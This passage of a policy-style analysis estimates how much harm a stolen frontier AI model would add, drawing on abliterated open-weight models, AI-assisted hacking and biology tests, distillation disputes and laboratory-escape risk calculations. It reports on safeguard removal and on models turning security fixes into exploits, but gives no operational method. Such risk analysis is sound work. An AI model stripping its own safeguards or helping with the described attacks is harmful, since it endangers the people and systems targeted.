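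Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some may instead have accepted a default setting or misunderstood the terms. Either way, the original developer cannot rely on a licence to control what happens several copies later.

Descriptions also get shorter, with a parent's on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derivatives have descriptions whose wording suggests a program wrote them. This makes it harder to establish where a model came from. The family trees are also incomplete because they depend on uploaders recording the parent, which someone who had fine-tuned stolen weights would have good reason not to do.

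### Versions without safeguards

Some derivatives are made to answer requests that the original model would refuse. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. A later CBS News search found more than 8,000. The two outlets may have counted differently, so the increase from 6,000 to 8,000 is uncertain, but a small difference in counting would not explain the tenfold rise since 2024.

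Both counts leave out models whose makers removed the safeguards in other ways or did not use the label. They also include near-duplicates, such as several sizes of the same altered model. The number of distinct models could therefore be higher or lower than the number of search results.

Downloads give a better idea of demand. The creator of one popular tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. The creator has an interest in making the tool look popular, and one person or automated system can download a model many times, so the number of users is probably far below 13 million.

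The creator also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Removing them from a larger model might take longer, but if a leaked model attracted similar attention, altered versions could circulate before the developer sent its first takedown notice.

Hugging Face does not seem to remove many of these models, since their number has risen tenfold. Thousands carry the label openly, so finding them is not the main difficulty. A ban on the label would work for a short time, but uploaders could then drop it, and the site would have to test which models refuse harmful requests.

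Hosts also have reasons not to remove modified models. Many open licences allow users to modify a model, and ordinary safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have commercial interests in AI. The companies argued that openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. A host could reasonably accept that argument and still remove the most dangerous versions.

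A host would have a much simpler reason to remove stolen weights than altered open-weight models, because the developer never agreed to the stolen weights' publication. GitHub disabled the Claude Code repositories soon after receiving a notice, even though the notice turned out to cover far too many repositories. Hosts may therefore be more cooperative after a theft than their slow removal of altered open-weight models suggests.

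### Where open-weight models are a poor stand-in

Legality affects who makes copies as well as who removes them. Companies can build products on an open-weight model, train their staff to use it and publish improvements. Most would avoid a stolen model for fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputation. A leaked model would probably have fewer derivatives than an open one of the same quality, and a larger share of its users might be people who already intended to break the law.

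The deterrent could still be weaker than it sounds. People shared LLaMA on well-known websites without Meta's permission, and many developers ignore the licence terms of models they obtained legally. Much would depend on whether the owner took anyone to court. A company protecting a frontier model worth billions of dollars would have more reason to sue than Meta had over LLaMA, since Meta published LLaMA's successor within months.

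Open-weight models also come in sizes that suit different users. A hobbyist could store the smallest LLaMA on an old laptop, but not Kimi K3. Kimi K3 already uses few bits per parameter, so quantisation would shrink it less than it did older models. At two bits per parameter, it would still take up 700 gigabytes and would probably give worse answers.

If a model of this size leaked, relatively few people would run it at home. More would rent hardware, and rental companies could refuse customers they recognised as using stolen weights. They might not recognise many, since a customer can rename the files. The model's size therefore limits casual use much more than it limits a well-funded group with its own machines.

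Open-weight models hosted on Hugging Face are easy to study because the site records downloads, shows how models are related, and lets anyone search for them by name. People sharing stolen weights could use BitTorrent or private servers instead, as the first people to share LLaMA did. Researchers would then have no reliable count of downloads, and could mistake a move to private channels for a loss of interest.

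Someone who stole a closed model and kept it secret would also have to work out alone how to run it. A public leak would bring in volunteers who could solve the problem for everyone, much as programmers quickly translated Claude Code.

Secrecy is the most serious problem with the comparison. The LLaMA and Claude Code leaks became known because people announced them. An intelligence service that stole a model would have no reason to upload it, record its parent or release its derivatives, and could fine-tune it many times without any of the results appearing on Hugging Face. A lack of public copies would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether a theft had happened or what the thief was doing.

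Records from open-weight models can help estimate what happens after a secret copy becomes public, but not how long it stays secret. The speed of LLaMA's leak is a poor guide to this too, because Meta had given the weights to outside researchers, who could share them easily and, unlike a rival company, had no competitive advantage to lose by doing so.

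## How much harm a copied model adds, and for how long

Some people who hold a stolen model could do the same damage with other tools, so even a complete list of holders would not show how much harm the theft had added. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating this added harm, which they call marginal risk. They compare openly available models with closed models or older technology such as web search. They wrote about models whose developers publish the weights, but the method also works for leaks.

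### Six questions about added risk

The method has six steps. The table gives each one as a question about a leaked model.

| Step | Question about a leak |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who has a copy, what might they do with it, and what resources do they have? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens anyway? |
| Existing defences | What already limits it, such as spam filters or criminal law? |
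| Evidence of added risk | What can the holders do that they could not do with other tools? |
| Ease of defence | How quickly could new defences make up the difference? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer, such as cheaper computing? |

Suppose a criminal group could break into 10 companies a year with its own skills, 14 with the best free model and 20 with a stolen frontier model. The leak adds 6 break-ins a year, because the group could have used the free model anyway. If the group could also reach 16 by disguising its requests to the developer's hosted service, the leak adds only 4.

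This comparison should also count the harm people can do through the hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards sometimes fail. A request to find flaws in a program may come from a criminal or from the engineer who maintains the program, and the model's developer can't always tell which.

In one of their two worked examples, they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at this with open models. In the other, they found a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Image editors and a bot that made over 100,000 such images already existed, but fine-tuned open models made it much easier for non-experts to target a specific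 person.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. For example, researchers might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is already on the internet. Their finding may be correct, but it does not show that the model adds risk.

The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have improved greatly since. The method covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and it does not weigh harm against benefits. There is also little evidence for the fourth step, which limits how reliable the answers are.

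### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The experiment ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

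Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people did in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and 5 of 76 did in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

There were too few successes to estimate the size of any effect well. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

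A statistical model combining results from all five tasks estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86 per cent. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but the model was chosen after the trial, so its estimates are weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

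Some of the difficulty came from using the models. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Beginners may not have recognised these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check this.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. The trial provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

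### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Hacking is easier to test because a model can do the whole task itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on simulated company networks with security flaws. One network has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stopped making progress. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse.

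AISI also gave the models 70 shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In similar tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

The simulated networks had nobody watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the tests did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. A well-defended company would probably be harder to attack. But AISI did little to tune the open models for the tests, so its results may slightly underestimate what those models can do.

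### From test scores to harm

Neither experiment measures the harm from a leak. In the laboratory trial, the control group had no AI models, whereas someone without access to a leaked model could still use a free one. To estimate what a leak adds, a trial would need to compare a closed model without safeguards with the best open-weight model. If the closed model raised the chance of success to 1.42 times the internet-only level and the open one raised it to 1.35 times, the leak would add little.

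AISI's comparison is closer to what is needed because it tests open and closed models on the same tasks. But it counts the steps completed in simulated attacks and doesn't measure losses. Estimating harm from the results would require the number of people who would try such attacks, their success rate against real defences and the losses from each success. A small improvement at a late step could matter more than a large one at the start if most attacks fail at the late step.

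If one attempt in a thousand succeeds without AI, a success ratio of 1.42 adds 0.42 successes per thousand attempts. That increase might be minor for fraud, but it would be a serious risk if a single success could start an epidemic.

### How a parity date limits the harm

In the example of the criminal group, the stolen model adds 6 break-ins a year until the parity date. The leak adds at most 2 break-ins in total if free models catch up after four months, and 3.5 if they take seven. These totals would roughly halve if free models closed the gap steadily instead of all at once.

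This limit applies only to the harm the leak adds. After the parity date, the group still breaks into 20 companies a year, but it could do so with a free model. A leak can therefore add little harm even when the danger to companies has grown.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. Both figures come from an index that combines results on many tests. The scores are uncertain. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the score of GPT-5.5, a leading closed model at the time.

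The lag also depends on the test. Researchers have measured it for GLM-5.2 in at least five ways. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports two of these measurements. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports another, based on a general index of AI ability.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
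|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined tests of overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

A developer estimating the harm from a theft also has to decide when to start counting. The lag is counted from the date the closed model is released to customers. If someone steals the model two months after that date, a four-month lag leaves the thief with two months of advantage. A thief who takes an unreleased model may have a much longer advantage, because the model may be months ahead of anything customers can use.

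The parity date should be the date when free models would have caught up without the leak. If the weights become public, other developers can study the model and use its answers to train their own, which might let free models catch up sooner. The harm from those improved models would also be partly due to the leak.

### Where the limit may fail

The published lags measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, but a thief's advantage depends on how long open models will take to reach the stolen model's level. Suppose closed models score 50 on some test in January and 60 in April, and the first open model to score 50 appears in May. The measured lag is four months. But if no open model reaches 60 until the following February, the April model keeps its advantage for ten months.

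Epoch AI's own figures suggest that this difference can be large. It describes the average gap in index scores as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The wait has also varied greatly between advances. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first capable open reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, appeared only four months after OpenAI's first, although it didn't fully catch up.

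A thief is also likely to want the model with the biggest lead in a dangerous ability, and an average lag may greatly understate that lead. CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. This is a reasonable comparison for a theft because CAISI tested Mythos Preview without the filters Anthropic runs alongside it, which a stolen copy would also lack.

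Mythos Preview was only about three months old in July, so the gap that month does not by itself prove that the lag is unusually long. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was still six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026.

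Parity also depends on at least one developer continuing to publish the weights of strong models. Meta published Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Epoch's data list its Muse Spark model, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's service. Alibaba also keeps the weights of some Qwen models private. If most developers did the same with their best models, a stolen model could keep its advantage for years. One developer that continued to publish would be enough to prevent this if its models were strong enough.

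Finally, most of the harm could come in the first few weeks. The criminal group might use the stolen model to find flaws that nobody has fixed yet and make 5 of its 6 extra break-ins in the first month. If free models caught up after four months, the leak's total would fall by at most one break-in. The date when free models catch up also doesn't limit the damage from a single attack, since four months may be enough time to attack a power grid or plan the release of a pathogen.

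AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally capable ones without safeguards. A leak shortens or eliminates that time, so the harm it adds depends on what defenders would have achieved in those months. If most companies would have left their systems unchanged, losing the time adds little harm.

### Copying abilities through a model's answers

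A developer can lose much of its advantage even if its weights never leak, because a competitor can use distillation, in which one model learns from the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. A competitor can distill a hosted model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, usually in breach of the terms of use.

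On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens of text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

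The advisory lists the models the companies copied, but parts of its evidence are weaker than its tone suggests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence that the state directed the copying. According to SecureWorld's summary, the copying helped DeepSeek train V3 and R1. But the list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after R1, so copying GPT-5 could only have helped train later versions.

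Companies have supported some of the accusations, though they have a commercial interest in making them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three of the six had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. The security firm Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

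If Graphistry is right, abilities from GPT-5.5 reached GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, less than eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Not all of them transferred, since GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on CAISI's browser test. A competitor that distils a model mainly gets the abilities covered by the answers it collects and may miss others, whereas a copy of the weights contains them all.

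Safeguards do not necessarily carry over either. Distilled models can appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost while losing some of their restrictions, according to an April 2026 White House memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo discussed restrictions meant to keep answers politically neutral, but restrictions that block help with hacking could be lost too.

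Distillation brings the parity date forward. This reduces the harm a later leak would add, since free models would already have more of the stolen model's abilities. But it also gives those abilities to many more people than a secret theft would, so the total harm to society could well be higher even though the leak's share is lower.

A developer can limit distillation because it still controls the service. The agencies recommend checking accounts more carefully and secretly giving suspected copiers less useful answers, which could also affect honest customers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plans will deter Chinese companies. If the measures work, open models may fall further behind, and a stolen copy would stay valuable for longer. Someone with the weights could also collect as many answers as they liked without an account.

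### How old weights can become more dangerous

Developers test a model with the prompts, tools and computing budget available at the time, and a thief may later have better ones. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without the formatting instructions that Z.ai supplied. Better software for running long tasks could make a larger difference, especially where a model would otherwise stall halfway through an attack.

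Kapoor and colleagues discuss image models that people fine-tuned on pictures of specific individuals. Tests of the original models would have missed most of the harm that came from this fine-tuning. For a leaked language model, the equivalent might be further training on successful attacks or laboratory records.

These improvements increase the harm a leak adds only while the leaked model is better than free ones. Once a free model is just as good, criminals can use the same tools with either. A fair estimate therefore has to improve both models at the same rate, rather than compare a leaked model using 2028 tools to a free model using 2026 tools.

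Cheaper hardware would similarly let more groups afford to run a stolen model the size of Kimi K3. If rental prices halved, the cost of running Kimi K3 continuously on Hyperstack's older processors would fall from $46,000 a month to $23,000. But hobbyists will probably get the same abilities from smaller new models first. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the abilities of frontier models within a year.

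### What brings the harm down

The cost of running a large model protects against occasional misuse more than against organised crime. AISI paid about $85 for one attempt at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, a month's rent for the Kimi K3 hardware would pay for about 540 attempts. An attacker who planned a few attempts would do better with a hosted service or a smaller model. The rent is a minor expense for a group making hundreds of attempts, or for one that could make millions of dollars from a single success.

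Security updates can help attackers until people install them, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This was a test by researchers, but it makes the low 2024 rating for automated hacking seem out of date. A stolen frontier model would probably add little to this threat, since a free model can already turn fixes into attacks.

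Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack and that stronger defences may lie at later stages. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and laboratories can restrict access to dangerous samples. The trial with novices did not test these barriers because the researchers supplied the materials. Screening would reduce the harm from both leaked and free models, so it would remain useful after the parity date.

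Defenders can also use equally capable models. After a leak, the developer still has its own copy and can offer it to banks, hospitals and software companies. These organisations have better access to their own systems than an attacker does and can search them for flaws first. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the 2026 break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

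*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, from The Next Web, quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Adaptation would then reduce the average harm but leave the slowest organisations exposed. Hospitals might benefit more from public money to update their computers than from better models.

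Harm can also outlast the advantage that caused it. If a group uses a stolen model to copy a million medical records, those records remain exposed even after a free model catches up. The leak adds no new harm after the parity date, but some victims may suffer for years from what happened before it.

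## Published risk estimates and what they leave out

Researchers usually estimate the danger of a laboratory escape by multiplying together the probability of an escape, the probability that it starts a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill. Fewer estimates exist for AI, and developers' safety rules mostly describe severe or irreversible harm in words rather than numbers.

### One year of influenza research

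In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and estimated how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on a deadly, easily transmissible influenza virus.

One published estimate starts from the four infections that American high-containment laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, that is a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Multiplying this by an estimated 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic gives a yearly pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.12 per cent per laboratory.

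Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1 per cent of infected people would die if the virus were much weakened, and 60 per cent if it were as deadly as H5N1 bird flu appears to be in people. With a world population of about 7 billion, as it was when they wrote, these figures imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying by the yearly risk gives between 1,700 and 1.9 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

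The original article put the lowest pandemic toll at 2 million, about a tenth of what its own figures imply. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) corrected it to 20 million and gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million, which matches the calculation above apart from rounding.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate is over a thousand times their lowest. The fatality rate accounts for a factor of 60, the probability of spread for a factor of 12, and the share of people infected for a factor of only 1.6. Better data on laboratory accidents would not narrow this range, because they used the same accident rate throughout.

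### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, ran some of the experiments that test whether influenza viruses can spread through the air between ferrets. In 2015, he argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that averages from other laboratories greatly overstated the risk from his own laboratory.

He excluded the four American infections because none involved a virus, and used a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten to allow for airtight cabinets, extra training and other precautions, then reduced it further because his staff were vaccinated and would receive antiviral drugs after an exposure. For a laboratory with ten workers, his estimate was less than one infection in a million years.

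He then reduced the probability of spread, assuming that vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus and that quarantine would cut transmission by another factor of 100. He halved the result because the viruses had adapted to ferrets, not people.

| Per laboratory per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an infection | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million | 2,000 times |
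| Probability that it spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Both together | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million times |

The two sides disagree most about what happens after a worker is infected. Fouchier also thought the assumed fatality rates and share of people infected were unrealistic, but he gave no alternative figures, so the factor of 40 million does not reflect that disagreement.

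### Precautions that fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to the large round numbers. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs together make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred times. They also pointed out that quarantine and prompt treatment help only if somebody notices the exposure.

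This second objection can be put into numbers. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed, which is within the 5 to 15 per cent range from the Dutch simulation of a laboratory escape. If both of Fouchier's hundredfold reductions apply in the other nine cases and neither applies in the unnoticed one, the average probability of spread falls by a factor of

1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 10

Fouchier's calculation uses a factor of 10,000 at this point. Replacing it with 10 changes his most pessimistic result from once in 33 billion years to about once in 33 million years. Vaccination would still help somewhat in unnoticed cases, so the true factor might be a little above 10.

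Quarantine might also achieve less than Fouchier assumed in the cases that staff do notice. He reasoned that it would reduce a worker's contacts outside the laboratory from about 100 to one partner or nobody. But a partner is much more likely to catch the virus than a stranger on a bus is. Households accounted for 30 per cent of transmission in the Dutch simulation, so quarantine would have to include the partner to reduce transmission by close to a hundredfold.

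Lipsitch and Inglesby made similar objections to the low infection rate. Even if no infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent they started with. That 0.2 per cent also comes partly from laboratories that already vaccinate and treat their workers, so reducing it further to account for vaccines and drugs counts some of their benefit twice. In three American incidents in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated, and good cabinets in the original laboratory cannot protect the people who receive it.

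Fouchier had a reasonable case for a lower figure than the average. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for extra precautions, and accepted that the viruses might turn out to be less dangerous in people than in ferrets. If only a quarter of them were highly dangerous to people, the estimated risk would fall by three quarters. They argued that the experiments would then also be a poor guide to which natural viruses to worry about, and identifying those viruses was one of the main reasons for doing the experiments.

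The reply also raises the possibility that a calculation with a tiny answer is wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier's reasoning is mistaken, and the true yearly risk in that case is 0.01 per cent (the lowest figure in the original estimate), the overall risk is about one in a million a year, over 30,000 times his highest figure. When an estimated probability is this low, the chance of an error in the model matters much more than the exact answer it gives.

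A similar dispute arose over a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. Klotz and Sylvester report that the first official assessment implied an over 70 per cent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape within 50 years. A revised version gave 0.11 per cent. A committee of the National Research Council criticised the revision for unsupported estimates of human error and for mishandling the way failures depend on one another.

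### Many laboratories over many years

Klotz and Sylvester calculated the risk for a whole field of research. If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape per year, ten laboratories have an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape in ten years. The chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic ranges from 1 to 30 per cent, depending on R0, the worker's commute and whether the authorities quarantine infected acquaintances in time.

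Their worst case uses the first Kansas assessment, which works out at 2.4 per cent a year. The chance of at least one escape is then 91 per cent, and multiplying by 30 per cent gives a 27 per cent chance of a pandemic. But this treats several escapes as if they were one. At 2.4 per cent a year, the ten laboratories would average 2.4 escapes in ten years, and each could start a pandemic. The chance that at least one does is

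1 − (1 − 0.024 × 0.3)^100 ≈ 51 per cent

Using an infection rate for cattle disease in one planned building makes the worst case nearly twice as bad as previously estimated, but that rate is weak evidence about influenza laboratories.

*Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) applied the same method to Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory per year. At that rate, thirty laboratories would have a 0.03 per cent chance of an escape over ten years. Klotz assumed that an escape would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people, which gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He remarked that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

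Klotz used Fouchier's figure for infections but not his figure for spread. With Fouchier's highest probability of spread, 0.003 per cent, the same calculation gives 1.3 deaths over ten years across all 30 laboratories. The result of 4,200 therefore depends almost entirely on whether one believes that vaccination, drugs and quarantine would contain an infection.

Fouchier also argued that a natural pandemic is far more likely than one from a laboratory, since natural pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, or a 3.3 per cent chance each year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 30 laboratories would add a 0.3 to 3.6 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. At the top of that range, this kind of research would roughly double the number of pandemics.

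### Small outbreaks and long ones

The time periods in the estimates mostly describe how long people take the risk, not how long the harm lasts. The table includes Righetti's (2025) model of AI-assisted attacks, from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

| Estimate | If an outbreak stays small | Periods of time used |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester | Counts as no pandemic | Ten years of research |
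| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Counts as no deaths | One year of research |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Counts as no pandemic | A century of risk; 1.6 million years of lost future after extinction |
| Righetti | Counts as no epidemic | One year of possible attacks; three years to reach 10,000 deaths |

Leaving out small outbreaks makes little difference to risk estimates for pandemic influenza, though it would omit nearly all the harm from anthrax. In the Dutch simulation, a contained influenza escape typically infected three people. Even if 60 per cent of them died, a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of such an escape would add only 0.004 expected deaths per laboratory-year, compared with at least 1,700 from pandemics.

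Leaving out later years has a larger effect. Lipsitch and Inglesby based the share of people infected on past pandemics and counted each death toll once. The influenza virus released in 1977 circulated for 32 years, and the illustrative calculation for those years gave a total two to six times as high as estimates for the first wave. A correction of that size would matter for a precise death toll, but it would not settle the argument with Fouchier, because the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 40 million.

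*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* is the only one of the four with a term for permanent loss. In it, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from Gryphon Scientific's range for American research accidents, 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gave a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year.

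They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 leads to human extinction or another permanent catastrophe. If humanity would otherwise have kept a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, extinction would eliminate 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. The expected loss from extinction is therefore between 256 million and 12.8 billion life-years per year of research.

For comparison, a pandemic that kills 4 to 80 million people, with 50 years of life lost per death, adds between 32,000 and 32 million life-years to the expected loss each year. The expected permanent loss is 400 to 8,000 times greater, although it follows only one pandemic in 10,000. This ratio depends on the one-in-10,000 figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. It also depends on how much future lives count. Yearly discount rates of 1 to 5 per cent, which give future benefits less weight, reduce the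 benefit of preventing extinction by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

They estimated the risk of extinction in two other ways. An informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median of 2 per cent by 2100 for an engineered pandemic. An extrapolation from the sizes of past wars and terrorist attacks gave about 0.005 to 0.014 per cent per century. The lowest result from the laboratory data, 0.00016 per cent per century, is less than a ten-thousandth of the survey figure.

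These estimates cover either a single pandemic or human extinction. None covers a pathogen like the 1977 influenza, which kept killing people for decades without threatening humanity's survival.

### A model of AI-assisted attacks

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found few previous attempts to turn tests of AI abilities into estimates of risk. His model covers attacks by one to five people who try to cause an epidemic without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. It multiplies the number of people at various levels of education by the shares who could make a virus, could avoid being stopped and would want to try. It then multiplies the result by the chance that the attack starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

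Righetti estimates the current risk of such an attack causing an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year. He then considers future AI systems that enable an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus and also help with planning. Without further safeguards, the risk would rise to about 1 per cent a year, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the latter figure. If AI also helped attackers identify new viruses, his central estimate would be 50,000 deaths a year.

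Righetti assumes a 20 per cent chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it does. The 20 per cent is probably this low because it includes attackers who make a virus that doesn't work or one to which people already have immunity. An attacker with a working virus could infect several people at once, and with an R of 2, ten initial infections would start an epidemic about 83 per cent of the time, even if the virus spread as unevenly as SARS.

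Righetti's estimate counts no deaths from attacks that fail to cause an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Including those deaths would add little. Even if every failed attack killed the maximum of 10,000 people, the current rate of about six failed attacks per thousand years would add 60 expected deaths a year. Righetti acknowledges that non-contagious agents such as anthrax need a separate model.

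With help from the Forecasting Research Institute, Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) for their estimates. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year now and 8,000 with the more capable AI. The group was small and was reviewing a report that already contained his figures, so their rough agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

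Evidence that an AI system can give this much help is still limited. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it. But the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17 per cent with AI, more than 10 percentage points higher than without it, so the trial does not rule out the increase Righetti considers.

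### From a yearly risk to a leak

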